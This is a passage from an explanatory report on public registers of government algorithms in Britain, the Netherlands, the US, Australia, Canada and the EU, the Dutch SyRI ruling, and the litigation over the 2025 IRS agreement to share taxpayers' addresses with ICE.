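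One supposed benefit of the standard is that it spares officials information requests by answering questions in advance. In 2025, however, DWP refused a request for information about the AI tools it was planning to put on the register because it would publish the information later. The commissioner rejected that reason on 24 September, in ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)* (2025). The Advances record came out 12 weeks later. The ruling may have hurried DWP along, but the government's own end-of-year deadline could explain the timing equally well.

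Information requests also have a serious drawback because they reward persistence, whereas a published record is at least the same for everyone. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, by Currie and Spring, examined requests about automated systems at the Department for Work and Pensions. It found that people who accepted the department's standard refusals did not see the same information as those who complained to the Information Commissioner.

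To make its findings equally easy to reach, the Public Law Project opened the Tracking Automated Government register in February 2023. It listed more than 40 tools when the official register had only a handful. The charity compiled the entries largely from information requests and public documents, so it could include tools whose owners had published nothing. But its register is limited to what a small organisation can find out and has the resources to keep current. An official record has the advantage of being written by the department itself, so a lawyer can hold the department to it.

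### Whether the records have made a difference

The two tiers grew out of research into what people wanted. In 2021 the research firm BritainThinks worked for three weeks with 36 members of the public and reported the results in *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*. Most participants knew little about algorithms in public services. They wanted anyone affected by a tool to be able to easily find a simple account of what it does, why officials use it and where to ask questions. They expected few ordinary people to read the technical detail, but thought it should be available for experts to examine.

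The form follows that advice closely, but the way people reach it does not. Tier 1 is on a register that claimants have to know about, not on the screen where they ask for an advance. DWP's general privacy policy mentions that it may use artificial intelligence to process people's data, but that would lead few readers to this model. Selman wants public bodies to tell people when an automated tool plays a part in a decision about them.

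GDS reports that in March 2026 it evaluated how well the records increase public understanding and trust, and that the work will inform future reporting, but its account of progress includes no findings. It describes the evaluation as an analysis of published records, which could establish whether the records are clear and complete. To find out whether people understand them, GDS would have to ask readers. Trust is also a doubtful measure of the scheme's success, because an honest record of a model that wrongly flags older claimants should make people trust that model less.

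Evidence that a record led someone to correct or withdraw a tool would be more persuasive. GDS's progress reports give the number of records and describe support for the teams that write them, but include no such case. Readers can filter the register, *Algorithmic transparency records*, for tools marked "Retired", but a department may retire a tool because a contract ended or a better product became available. Completing the form may also have benefits that outsiders cannot see. A department has to find out which tools it uses and name a senior official responsible for each, and a team that cannot fill in the performance field may test its model as a result.

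The pressure to retrain the Advances model came from the fairness analysis and the committee, months before the record appeared. DWP wrote to the committee again about the model's effectiveness in July 2026, according to the listing for *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

The record played a small part in one official inquiry, as reassurance. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens who settled in Britain before Brexit, looked into whether the model discriminated by nationality. It closed the inquiry in August 2026 without further action, and IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) lists the existence of the record among its assurances. The IMA relied mainly on classified information that DWP showed IMA staff during discussions and a visit,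 which satisfied them that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". Teresa cannot see that information, and it does not settle her question. A model that never receives a claimant's nationality can still flag foreigners more often if it uses facts associated with being foreign, such as a short work history in Britain. DWP withheld the fields that might show whether this model does so.

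## Registers and inventories in other countries

Few governments have a compulsory scheme like Britain's. Of 36 countries that the OECD surveyed, 35 used AI in government, but only three reported a compulsory list of uses, and another ten had voluntary lists. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites these figures and compares 8,368 records from inventories covering 72 countries. Most of the inventories have fields for a basic description of each system. Few have fields for how to appeal, the risks, the law that permits the system or whether an outsider has evaluated it.

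Das and Guha distinguish between information that a form never requests and information that officials leave out. A government can fix the first problem by adding a question, but fixing the second requires someone with the authority to press officials for an answer. Both problems occur in the five schemes below.

| Scheme | Duty | Each entry describes | Main gaps | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Voluntary | One algorithm | Bodies that choose not to take part | 1,450 entries (June 2026) |
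| United States | Yearly, by law | One use of AI | Defense, intelligence, common commercial products | 3,611 entries (for 2025) |
| Australia | Government policy | One agency's approach to AI | Defence, intelligence, individual systems | No central list |
| Canada | Government strategy | One system | Most federal bodies have no entry | 409 entries (November 2025) |
| European Union | Law, not yet in application | One high-risk system | Police and migration entries closed to the public | None due before December 2027 |

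### The Netherlands

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public algorithm registers in September 2020. Less than a month later, the philosopher Luciano Floridi praised them for treating AI as an ordinary public utility. He thought that exaggerated fears were keeping people from benefiting from AI, that cities could easily add more systems to the registers, and that officials would behave better simply because someone might be watching.

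Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, replied that the registers left out the systems people had most reason to fear. Amsterdam's had three entries, for checking parked cars, sorting complaints about public spaces and estimating which homes were illegal holiday lets, and none on welfare or policing. It covered only the city's own systems. An entry on cameras that monitored crowds during the pandemic did not mention that police had tested facial recognition in the same places, and the parking entry left out the scanning vehicles that private companies drove through the same streets. The register also left out the data the city bought from companies and the data it shared with them.

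Cath and Jansen's deeper objection is that a register usually describes a system after officials have decided to use it, so residents are invited to discuss how the system works but not whether the city should have it. They call this "ethics theater", although they also consider the registers a laudable first step.

In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied a Dutch city whose register includes Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. The city labels Avola high risk, so Cath and Jansen were partly wrong to doubt that the most sensitive systems would ever appear in registers. The entry describes the data Avola uses, the laws it applies, the caseworker's role and how to complain. This is more than is requested for most of the inventories that Das and Guha compared.

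The Dutch government's national Algorithm Register opened in December 2022 with 109 algorithms from 14 organisations. By 5 June 2026 it had 1,450 algorithms and 513 member organisations, according to the register's *Dashboard* (2026). Coverage is uneven. Amsterdam has 69 entries and The Hague 43, while Maastricht and Dordrecht have joined but published nothing.

Nobody in Britain knows how many tools the official records leave out, but Dutch auditors measured the gap in their country's register by asking government organisations what they used. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used, and only 5% were in the register. Many of the systems were experiments, so not all of them needed an entry. But the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of their systems, and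 the auditors found that organisations had an incentive to classify systems as low risk.

More recent counts differ sharply between agencies. Customs identified 48 algorithms with a significant effect on people or businesses and published all of them, according to the Dutch government. The tax administration identified 84, had dealt with 39 and published 35 descriptions. It has published fewer descriptions than it has identified algorithms partly because it combines related algorithms into one entry and some of the remainder will never go into use.

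Entries can also be incomplete. A tax administration entry on the Dutch government's Algorithm Register describes algorithms for provisional income tax assessments, but its impact assessment field contains only the words "Field not filled in". The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found in *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (2025) that officials had carried out a fundamental rights assessment for only 5% of the registered algorithms. More than half of municipalities had registered no algorithms.

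The authority wants parliament to make registration compulsory, as does Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights group that found municipalities unprepared to share information about their algorithms. Andries Kok, a director at the association of Dutch municipalities, opposes a legal duty, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes*. He accepts that many municipalities do nothing, but is encouraged that more are joining. Maastricht's page is still empty after three and a half years of voluntary registration, which is a good argument for a duty. But a duty would not help where officials do not realise that a tool belongs in the register. Researchers who studied how Dutch agencies select cases for fraud checks suspected this was happening, according to the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026).

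### The United States

The Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in 2022 as part of a defence bill, requires US federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year. The White House's Office of Management and Budget decides what they must report. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 uses the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a research institute, told FedScoop that the increase probably came from both better reporting and more AI, and also from NASA, whose list had grown a lot. Most of the uses were still pilots or had not yet reached the pilot stage.

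The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets other agencies certify that they use common commercial products without listing each use. This is reasonable for an assistant that drafts emails, since 50 nearly identical entries would not be useful. Agencies must still list any "high-impact" use, which broadly means one where AI output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The agency itself judges whether a use meets this definition. For example, if officers used an ordinary chatbot to summarise asylum files, their managers would have to decide whether the summaries were a principal basis for the rulings.

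An agency with a high-impact AI use must test it, assess its effects, monitor it and offer people a way to appeal. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial tally of the published data, counts 445 high-impact uses and only 16 with an appeal process. For each safeguard, about seven in ten agencies reported nothing. A blank does not prove that a safeguard is missing, because some systems were not yet in use and agencies had until April 2026, after they had compiled their lists, to put the safeguards in place. Still, a person harmed by one of these systems cannot tell from a blank whether they can appeal. GAO, the audit office of Congress, had already reviewed earlier inventories from 23 civilian agencies and told 15 of them to add information that the rules required.

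A 2023 California law requires the state's Department of Technology to compile an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems, which the law defines as systems that assist or replace human judgement in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. In 2025 the department reported that it had asked nearly 200 state bodies and that none of them used such a system.

The news site CalMatters pointed to two agencies that seemed to contradict this. California's prison system uses COMPAS, the reoffending software from the Loomis case. The state's unemployment office had used software to score claims for fraud. It stopped payments on about 1.1 million claims during the pandemic, and more than half later proved legitimate, according to the legislature's analysts. The department said it knew only what agencies had reported to it.

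Agencies may have reasoned that a person made the final decision in each case, but that would be a weak excuse because the law also covers systems that only assist a person's decision. Some agencies may also have stopped using a system before the survey. The department could have checked the answers against the state's contracts with software vendors and its payments to them. Procurement records are useful for this because officials create them to pay vendors, whether or not they consider the product risky.

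### Australia

Australia requires agencies to describe their general approach to AI, not each system. Since February 2025, most federal agencies have had to publish a transparency statement covering why they use AI, how they monitor it and where it might significantly affect the public without human involvement. They must update the statement at least once a year. The policy exempts defence and the intelligence agencies.

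*Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* (Johnson, 2026) describes how researchers at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S) tested the requirement. They first looked for statements with basic internet searches, as a member of the public might. They then worked through lists of agencies from the information commissioner's office and the Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy. Finally, they judged whether each statement met the official standard and would inform an interested reader.

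Very few AI transparency statements had the clear, direct link that the Digital Transformation Agency recommends. The researchers found no statement for 30 bodies that the policy might cover, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). The Digital Transformation Agency considers bodies on that list to be outside the policy, so the figure is not a count of breaches. But if specialists cannot tell which agencies the policy covers, residents have little chance of noticing a missing statement. ADM+S wants the government to publish a definitive list of the agencies covered.

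Some of the statements the researchers found were detailed, but others left out compulsory points even though the agency used AI, which the researchers called "outright non-compliance". ADM+S recommends putting all the statements in one place, considering penalties, and rewriting the standard so that agencies cannot satisfy it with empty wording. One central page would be the easiest improvement, but a benefit claimant might learn only that the agency uses AI to "support service delivery", even from a perfect statement. Australia also has a library of individual AI uses, but Das and Guha did not count it as a separate source in their comparison because readers need special membership to see it.

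### Canada

Canada has published detailed assessments of a few systems for years and recently added short descriptions of many more. A 2019 Treasury Board directive requires federal agencies to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they put an automated decision system into use, and to publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire about matters such as the system's data and its effect on people's rights, health and finances. The score places the system on one of four levels. The agency's duties increase with the level, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. A claimant who finds the assessment can learn how serious the agency considers the risk and what it must do about it.

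The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced the broader register on 28 November. The government had promised the register in a strategy for the public service, and describes the first edition as an early version for gathering feedback. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials compiled it from existing material, including impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access to information requests. Global News reported that Joanna Redden, a university researcher, had already built a public database of hundreds of federal AI uses.

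Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries in the Canadian government's AI register. The entries came from 42 organisations, while the government has more than 200 departments and agencies. Some of the others may not use AI, but readers cannot tell which. Each entry names the vendor, if there is one, and Microsoft appears in 46. Entries also list the government's collections of personal information that a system uses. The border agency's entry for a tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods lists 28 of these collections, the most in the register. A traveller could use that entry to ask what the collections contain. But about a quarter of all entries do not specify what data the system uses.

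Das and colleagues found that 86% of the systems were for internal use, and that officials described most of them as tools for saving time. The entries rarely covered how staff learn to use a system, when they may overrule it or how often it fails. For example, the government's entry on software that checks identity documents says the process works automatically "when certain criteria are met", without specifying them. An applicant with a blurred scan or an unusual document would want to know the criteria and who deals with the exceptions. Das and colleagues studied only the register, so they could not tell whether agencies had good procedures that the entries left out.

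### The European Union

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, creates a public database of high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and access to benefits. A company must register a system before selling it, and a public authority must register before using it. The company must describe the system's purpose, data and basic logic, and the authority must summarize its assessments of the system's effects on fundamental rights and privacy. These summaries should give readers some information about risks, which few of the registers in Das and Guha's comparison include questions about. Registration will be legally required in all member countries.

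The rules are much weaker for police, migration, asylum and border control. Systems used in these areas go into a closed section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. Even there, the company need not describe the system's data or logic, and the police force or border agency need not supply summaries of its assessments. Regulators will therefore have to ask for the most useful information separately.

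Some secrecy about police and migration systems is justified, because a smuggler could exploit a list of the factors that trigger a search. But Canada's border agency has publicly named its tool for flagging travellers and the datasets behind it, and Dutch Customs has published descriptions of 48 algorithms. The European Union could similarly publish the name, purpose and user of most police and migration systems and keep only the sensitive details secret. Migrants have particular reason to want this because many cannot vote in the country assessing them.

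The database will also miss some important programs. The Dutch data protection authority points out that governments can award or recover benefits using simple decision rules that are not AI. Spain's BOSCO applies rules that programmers wrote by hand, so it could fall outside the law. Countries would still need national registers that cover all algorithms.

The obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records the June vote to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The change is now in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. Lawmakers wanted time to prepare technical standards. That is a good reason to delay the testing of complex products but not the publication of a list,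 because a company can give a product's name and purpose without a finished standard.

A company can decide that its AI system is not high-risk even though it is used in a listed area, for instance because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that the Commission proposed to stop requiring such companies to register in the database, but negotiators restored the requirement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. Dutch auditors found an incentive to classify systems as low risk, and a public entry at least lets a journalist or a competitor see that a company has claimed the exemption and challenge it.

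### Who uses the registers, and for what

The Dutch government commissioned a study of what people wanted from its national algorithm register. For ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a researcher interviewed 50 people in 43 sessions and watched them use the site. Only four sessions were with ordinary citizens and two with journalists, while eight each were with regulators and specialists. The study can show what confuses readers, but not how many people visit the register or why.

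Just over half of the interviewees thought the site worked well. The most common complaint among all interviewees was about empty or badly completed fields. Many could not find the full list of algorithms without the researcher's help, and a search for the Dutch verb "to park" returned nothing, although searching for its stem worked. Interviewees also suggested easier browsing by organisation, because people with a problem usually know which agency they are dealing with but not the name of its algorithm. The government could fix all of these faults cheaply.

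De Troya and colleagues asked whether informed readers could use a register entry to work out how a system might go wrong. Eight city staff, municipal ombudsmen and members of civil society groups together mapped Avola and the people and rules around it. They identified dangers that the researchers say nobody could have seen from the register alone, including wrongful refusals of welfare, gradually declining performance and having no way to contest a mistake. The study was small and covered one tool, but its participants were more expert than almost any claimant would be.

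Rotterdam's auditors found it unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform. De Troya and colleagues describe a growing view that registers should serve intermediaries, such as ombudsmen and campaign groups, who can act for the people affected. This is sensible as long as those intermediaries can get the records that the register leaves out. A Dutch municipal ombudsman can compel the city to cooperate with an investigation, while a campaign group usually has to send an information request and wait.

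Some evidence supports Floridi's hope that officials would behave better if they were watched, though the improvement seems to begin before anyone reads an entry. De Troya and colleagues cite Nieuwenhuizen (2025), who found that registers have a "disciplinary effect" because staff have to take stock of their algorithms, identify the risks and check that safeguards exist. A compulsory internal inventory could produce much of this benefit without publication. But knowing that the inventory will be published gives staff a reason to finish it, and the blank fields in the Dutch and American lists suggest that many staff need that pressure.

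Registers also have a less straightforward effect on trust than governments tend to assume. In 2023 the Dutch researcher Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen published two experiments in which people read about a refused visa application and a suspicion of welfare fraud. The descriptions varied whether outsiders could inspect the algorithm and whether officials explained the decision. Explanations increased trust more than access did, though the effects were not consistent across the two situations. Since a register mainly provides access, these results suggest that a government that wants applicants to trust its decisions would do better to explain each refusal.

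Examples of officials changing or stopping a system because of a register entry are hard to find. Amsterdam's crowd monitor disappeared from the register's homepage in 2021, but Cath and Jansen could not establish why. The city that de Troya and colleagues studied lists two retired systems, one of which monitored improper waste disposal, but they do not attribute either retirement to the register. Entries may still have contributed to changes, since there is rarely a record of a council member reading one and asking a question. The best-documented shutdown of a Dutch system had other causes.

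### How journalists and judges ended SyRI

System Risk Indication (SyRI) let Dutch agencies combine records, such as those on work, tax, benefits, housing and debt, to identify people who might be committing fraud. Parliament gave it a detailed legal basis in 2014, and officials used it in poorer neighbourhoods. They did not have to inform the residents whose data they had analysed. The government also refused to publish the risk model, arguing that people could change their behaviour to avoid detection.

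Journalists and campaigners made SyRI a public controversy. Civil rights groups sued in 2018, and the trade union FNV, which also organised residents in Rotterdam, later joined the case. In June 2019 the newspaper de Volkskrant reported that SyRI had not uncovered any fraud. Rotterdam's mayor ended the city's project the following month after a dispute with the ministry over which data it could use. The reporting undermined the main argument for the system, but the national law remained, so the ministry could have started again in another city.

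On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, though it accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. Because the government would not disclose the risk model, the judges could not check how it worked or whether it discriminated against poor people and migrants. This secrecy was a central reason they found that the law failed to strike a fair balance. The government did not appeal.

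The judges therefore did not need to see the model, much as the Houston teachers won protection from scores that they could not verify. By refusing disclosure, the government kept the model's details secret but lost the whole system. The lawsuit depended on organisations that had lawyers, money and two years to pursue it, and on enough public information about the law to show what SyRI was allowed to do.

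Cath and Jansen doubt that a register would have helped, because a government so secretive about SyRI would probably not have listed it. Even if Amsterdam had listed it, residents of other cities where officials used SyRI would have learned nothing from Amsterdam's site. If a national register had been required to list SyRI, people in the affected neighbourhoods could have learned years earlier that it existed, but not whether it had flagged their household.

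In research that the interior ministry sent to parliament in June 2026, Dutch agencies reported that their decisions still do not mention when automated risk selection has played a part. Some are preparing to include this information, and the government is studying whether to change administrative law.

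## The US agreement to share tax records with immigration enforcement

On 7 April 2025 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, agreed to give taxpayers' addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which finds and deports people who are in the country illegally. The arrangement resembled SyRI, which combined records that people had given to different Dutch agencies for different reasons. The public saw the text of the agreement only because community groups had already sued.

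Many immigrants without legal status pay income tax, using a number that the IRS issues to people who cannot get a Social Security number. For years the IRS told them that their details would stay with the tax authorities. *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (Edwards, 2026), an appeals court ruling on the agreement, notes that the IRS said in 2017 that it had no authority to share tax data with ICE, and that under its staff manual, requests for addresses alone were invalid.

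### What the memorandum allowed

Congress made tax records confidential in 1976, after the Watergate scandal and White House attempts to harass people on an "enemies list". Section 6103 of the tax code forbids officials to disclose them unless an exception applies. One exception, for non-tax criminal investigations, excludes most information that came from the taxpayer. Congress specified that a name, address or taxpayer number does not count as such information, so under this exception the address on a tax return has less protection than the wages on the same form.

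The memorandum sets out how ICE could use the exception. For each person, ICE had to give a name and address, the tax years concerned, the crime under investigation, the date and case number of a final deportation order, and the reason the information was relevant. It also had to identify the officers "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation. The main crime the two agencies expected to cover was failing to leave the country within 90 days of a deportation order. The IRS would return incomplete requests. For complete ones, it would supply the person's last known address or answer "no match". The IRS might have a newer address than the one ICE provided, and requiring ICE to provide one keeps it from asking about people it can barely identify.

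ICE also accepted many safeguards, listed in the copy of the agreement attached to *Declaration of Kathleen Evey Walters*, a court statement by the IRS's chief privacy officer (Walters, 2025). ICE had to log what it did with the data, restrict access, report suspected misuse within 24 hours and disclose any use of tax information for AI. The IRS could inspect ICE's premises and test its computers. But the memorandum gives no rights to third parties, including the taxpayers, and the watchdog group American Oversight (2025) objected that it provides for no independent oversight. IRS inspections are better than none, but the IRS was a party to the agreement, which its parent department, the Treasury, had signed.

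### The blacked-out words

The government filed the memorandum in court on the day it was signed, to oppose the community groups' request for an injunction. Walters swore that the copy was "true and complete", although officials had redacted much of it. In an email two days later, a government lawyer said that the redactions protected "law enforcement techniques and procedures". The lawyer would not show the full text even to opposing lawyers who had promised to keep it confidential, according to Centro de Trabajadores Unidos' *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Production of Unredacted Exhibit* (2025). The groups replied that a department head must personally consider and explain such a secrecy claim, and that they could not answer a defence based on a document they could not read.

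They apparently received the full text at a hearing on 16 April, under an order to keep it confidential. American Oversight asked the court on 1 May to make the records public. Judge Dabney Friedrich ordered the release of nearly the whole memorandum on 12 May, and the government filed it publicly the next day.

Most of the redacted passages showed that ICE wanted addresses. American Oversight's *Here’s What the Government Tried to Keep Hidden in the IRS-ICE Data-Sharing* (2025) lists redactions that include "address information" and "Search for the last known address". Officials also redacted most of the details ICE would send to identify people, such as dates of birth, citizenship, and FBI and fingerprint numbers.

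The best argument for these redactions is that people who knew about the arrangement might give the IRS an old address or stop filing. But the technique was hardly secret, because The New York Times had reported on 28 February that immigration officials wanted 700,000 addresses from the IRS. Knowing that ICE matches people by date of birth also seems unlikely to help anyone avoid it. The redactions may even have frightened people more than the facts justified, because taxpayers who read the first version could not tell whether the IRS was also sharing details of their employers, incomes and children.

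The memorandum left important details, including the databases involved and the method of transmission, to a separate implementation agreement. The agencies completed that agreement on 18 April and could not transfer any data before then.

### From two refusals to 47,289 addresses

Internal records the government had to produce in a second lawsuit show that ICE asked for far more than the memorandum allowed. *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) describes three requests.

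| Date of request | What ICE wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Addresses, Social Security numbers, relatives and internet data for about 700,000 people with deportation orders | The IRS refused |
| Mid-June 2025 | Tax information on ICE's "full alien population" of over 7 million | The IRS refused |
| 27 June 2025 | Last known addresses of about 1.28 million people | The IRS supplied 47,289 on 7 August |

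In June, an ICE official wrote that the request's "primary goal" was to add recent addresses to the agency's data, which is different from investigating a particular crime. IRS lawyers rejected the request because it lacked most of what the memorandum required. The legal official involved in that rejection was due to review the next request, but Treasury officials told IRS staff to get approval from a different official, who gave it the same day.

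ICE also had other sources of data. In February 2025, the acting head of the Social Security Administration gave it tens of thousands of immigrants' addresses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Scott Bessent*. The memorandum does not cover that transfer, so even a complete copy would not have shown readers all the data ICE received.

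The IRS used a computer program to process the 1.28 million names. If ICE had supplied a Social Security number, the program looked for a taxpayer with the same name and number. It checked only that the address field contained five or nine digits, as a zip code would, and did not compare ICE's address with the one on file. If ICE sent a taxpayer's name and number with the address "Unknown Address 60623", the program would send back the person's current street address. Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses* reports that a judge later remarked that "Don't Care 12345" would have worked too.

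The government admitted on 11 February 2026 that it had supplied addresses in response to incomplete requests. An IRS official estimated that this affected fewer than 5% of the 47,289 people, counting only those whose address from ICE was visibly deficient, such as one without a street name. Two weeks later Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Judge Says IRS ‘Violated the IRC Approximately 42,695 Times’*. She counted everyone the program had matched by number, because the IRS had not confirmed for any of them that ICE had supplied the taxpayer's address. The other 4,594 matches did use the address.

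### What the judges decided

Three lawsuits challenge the sharing. Their results can look contradictory because they concern different things. The dates of the rulings come mainly from the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026).

| Case | What it challenges | Rulings | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* | The memorandum itself | Injunction refused on 12 May 2025; refusal upheld on 24 February 2026 | No injunction |
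| *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS* | How the IRS carried it out | Sharing blocked on 21 November 2025; block upheld on 8 September 2026 | Block in force |
| *Community Economic Development Center v. Bessent* | The sharing and ICE's use of the data | ICE and its parent department barred from using the data on 5 February 2026 | Appeal heard on 7 October; ruling awaited |

In the first case, the appeals court in Washington held that the tax code clearly allows the IRS to give out an address in response to a valid request. The IRS's old manual could not change that, because courts decide for themselves what a statute means. The court also held that the memorandum was only a statement of policy and so could not be challenged in this way. The court expressly did not address what the agencies had done after signing it.

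The second case concerned ICE's claim that one employee was "personally and directly engaged" in more than a million investigations. Spending one minute on each person would have taken that employee over ten years of full-time work. The government argued that an officer could be directly engaged in an investigation that begins with "a high-level view of agency data". Kollar-Kotelly rejected this, holding that passing information along to others is not enough. She also found that the IRS had abandoned a long-standing policy of confidentiality without explaining why or considering the people who had relied on it.

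The appeals court agreed in September 2026 that the procedure was probably unlawful, both because ICE did not have to supply a real address and because the data went to people who were not working on the cases. The court allowed the challenge partly because the IRS's procedure departed from the terms of the agencies' memorandum. Publication of the memorandum let outsiders compare the IRS's conduct with those terms. Still, the most damaging evidence came from internal emails, a government lawyer's answer at a hearing and the IRS's admission, none of which the public would have had without litigation.

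The Justice Department says that the agreement lets officials enforce criminal immigration law and that the law authorises it. The memorandum cites President Trump's January 2025 order to identify and remove people in the country illegally. *Government Seeks to Resume Taxpayer Info Sharing With ICE* (Sikes, 2026) reports that the department argued in a June 2026 brief that an injunction was hindering criminal investigations. The Washington appeals court answered a similar complaint by saying "that's a gripe with Congress, not the court", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*. The court's answer seems right as a matter of law. Some of the people on ICE's list may well have committed the crime of staying after a deportation order, and the ruling does not stop ICE from requesting their addresses properly, one investigation at a time.

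The block also requires the IRS to notify the trial court before it makes further disclosures of this kind, though it can do so under seal so that suspects do not find out. This limited disclosure is useful because a judge can check a request before the IRS releases the address, when a mistake is still easy to correct.

The remaining appeal is before a court in Boston, where the government contends that the community organisations have no right to sue (Shaw, *Gov Urges 1st Circuit to Lift Block on IRS-ICE Data Sharing*). At the October hearing, judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the tax code could let it target nearly anyone's returns (Law360, *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*). If the government wins this appeal, ICE could again use the addresses it already has, but the Washington ruling would still restrict new transfers.

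The second lawsuit also alleges a broader policy of pooling tax data across the government, which the IRS says does not exist. As evidence, the plaintiffs cite a change to a technology contract. They say the IRS hired a company to help customer service staff look up taxpayers, then modified the scope of work and issued new task orders for the company to build a single database of all taxpayer information. If this is true, someone who looked only for data-sharing agreements would have missed the database, because the evidence was in the procurement records.

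### The notices that American law already requires

To prevent secret government databases, the Privacy Act of 1974 requires US federal agencies to publish a notice for each system of records, meaning a set of files that they search by name or identifying number. The notice lists the kinds of people and data in the files, where the data comes from, and the "routine uses" for which the agency shares it with others. An agency must publish any new routine use 30 days in advance and invite comments.

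A 1988 amendment regulates computer matching, in which agencies compare their files automatically. The agencies must sign an agreement that states the purpose, legal authority, expected results and data to be used, and explains how staff will verify a match before acting on it. They must send the agreement to Congress, make it available to anyone who asks, and publish a notice at least 30 days before the matching starts.

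These rules apply to a "matching program," which Congress defined narrowly. The term mainly covers checks on people who receive federal benefits, the recovery of debts from those programs, and comparisons of federal payroll or personnel files. It does not cover finding people for immigration enforcement. Congress also excluded some matching by law enforcement agencies that are already investigating named people. The agencies therefore probably had no duty under the Act to publish the memorandum as a matching agreement, even for an exchange of 1.28 million names. However, a comparison that can lead to deportation deserves at least as much notice as a check for overpaid benefits.

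The agencies treated the rules on record systems as relevant. In the memorandum, each agreed to use "System(s) of Records", the Privacy Act's term, and left the systems' names to the implementation agreement. But the notices for such systems would have been of little help to a taxpayer. In its standing notices for tax files, the IRS says that it discloses tax information only as section 6103 allows, which was equally accurate when it was refusing requests for addresses and when it had decided to accept them. The Act also lets an agency give records to a law enforcement agency at the written request of that agency's head, without announcing a new routine use.

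The Privacy Act also does not protect immigrants who are neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents. The plaintiffs in the second lawsuit alleged a violation of the Act, but the rulings that blocked the sharing were based on the tax code and the duty to explain a change of policy, not on a missing notice.

### Britain's register of agreements

Britain routinely lists some of its data-sharing agreements. The Digital Economy Act 2017 gave certain public bodies new powers to share personal data to improve public services, collect debts owed to the public sector and combat fraud. Under the accompanying code of practice, bodies that use these powers report their agreements for a public register, which the government publishes on GOV.UK. An entry identifies the agreement, the organisations involved, the power they rely on, the purpose and the dates. A resident who has fallen behind with her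 council tax could use the register to find out whether her council has an agreement to get information from the tax authority, without having to suspect that one exists or sue anyone.

The register's main gap is that it covers only agreements made under those powers. British agencies can share data under many other laws. The 2017 power to share data for public services is meant for helping people, so an agreement to trace them for deportation would need a different legal basis. The Home Office had such an agreement in 2017 with NHS Digital, the health service's data agency, which supplied the addresses of patients suspected of immigration offences. The agreement relied on other powers, so it was outside the register's scope. Ministers sharply restricted it the following year, after doctors and MPs warned that it would frighten sick people away from treatment.

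An entry is also only a summary, so a reader can learn that two bodies share data and why, but needs the agreement itself to check the conditions. An entry written at the start also cannot include how many records were later shared. If the United States had kept a similar list covering all agencies, taxpayers could have learned of the memorandum without a court case, but not that the IRS would accept five random digits as an address.

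The timing of publication would matter more than the format. In March 2025 Friedrich refused to block the sharing in advance, partly because a single news report did not show that harm was imminent, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*. The groups had no text to show her because the agencies had not yet signed an agreement. A rule like Slovakia's for contracts would prevent the agencies from sharing data until they had published the agreement, so people could challenge it before the IRS shared their records. The rule would not guarantee a different result, since the memorandum was public for 12 weeks before the IRS handed over the addresses.

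### Whether people stop filing taxes

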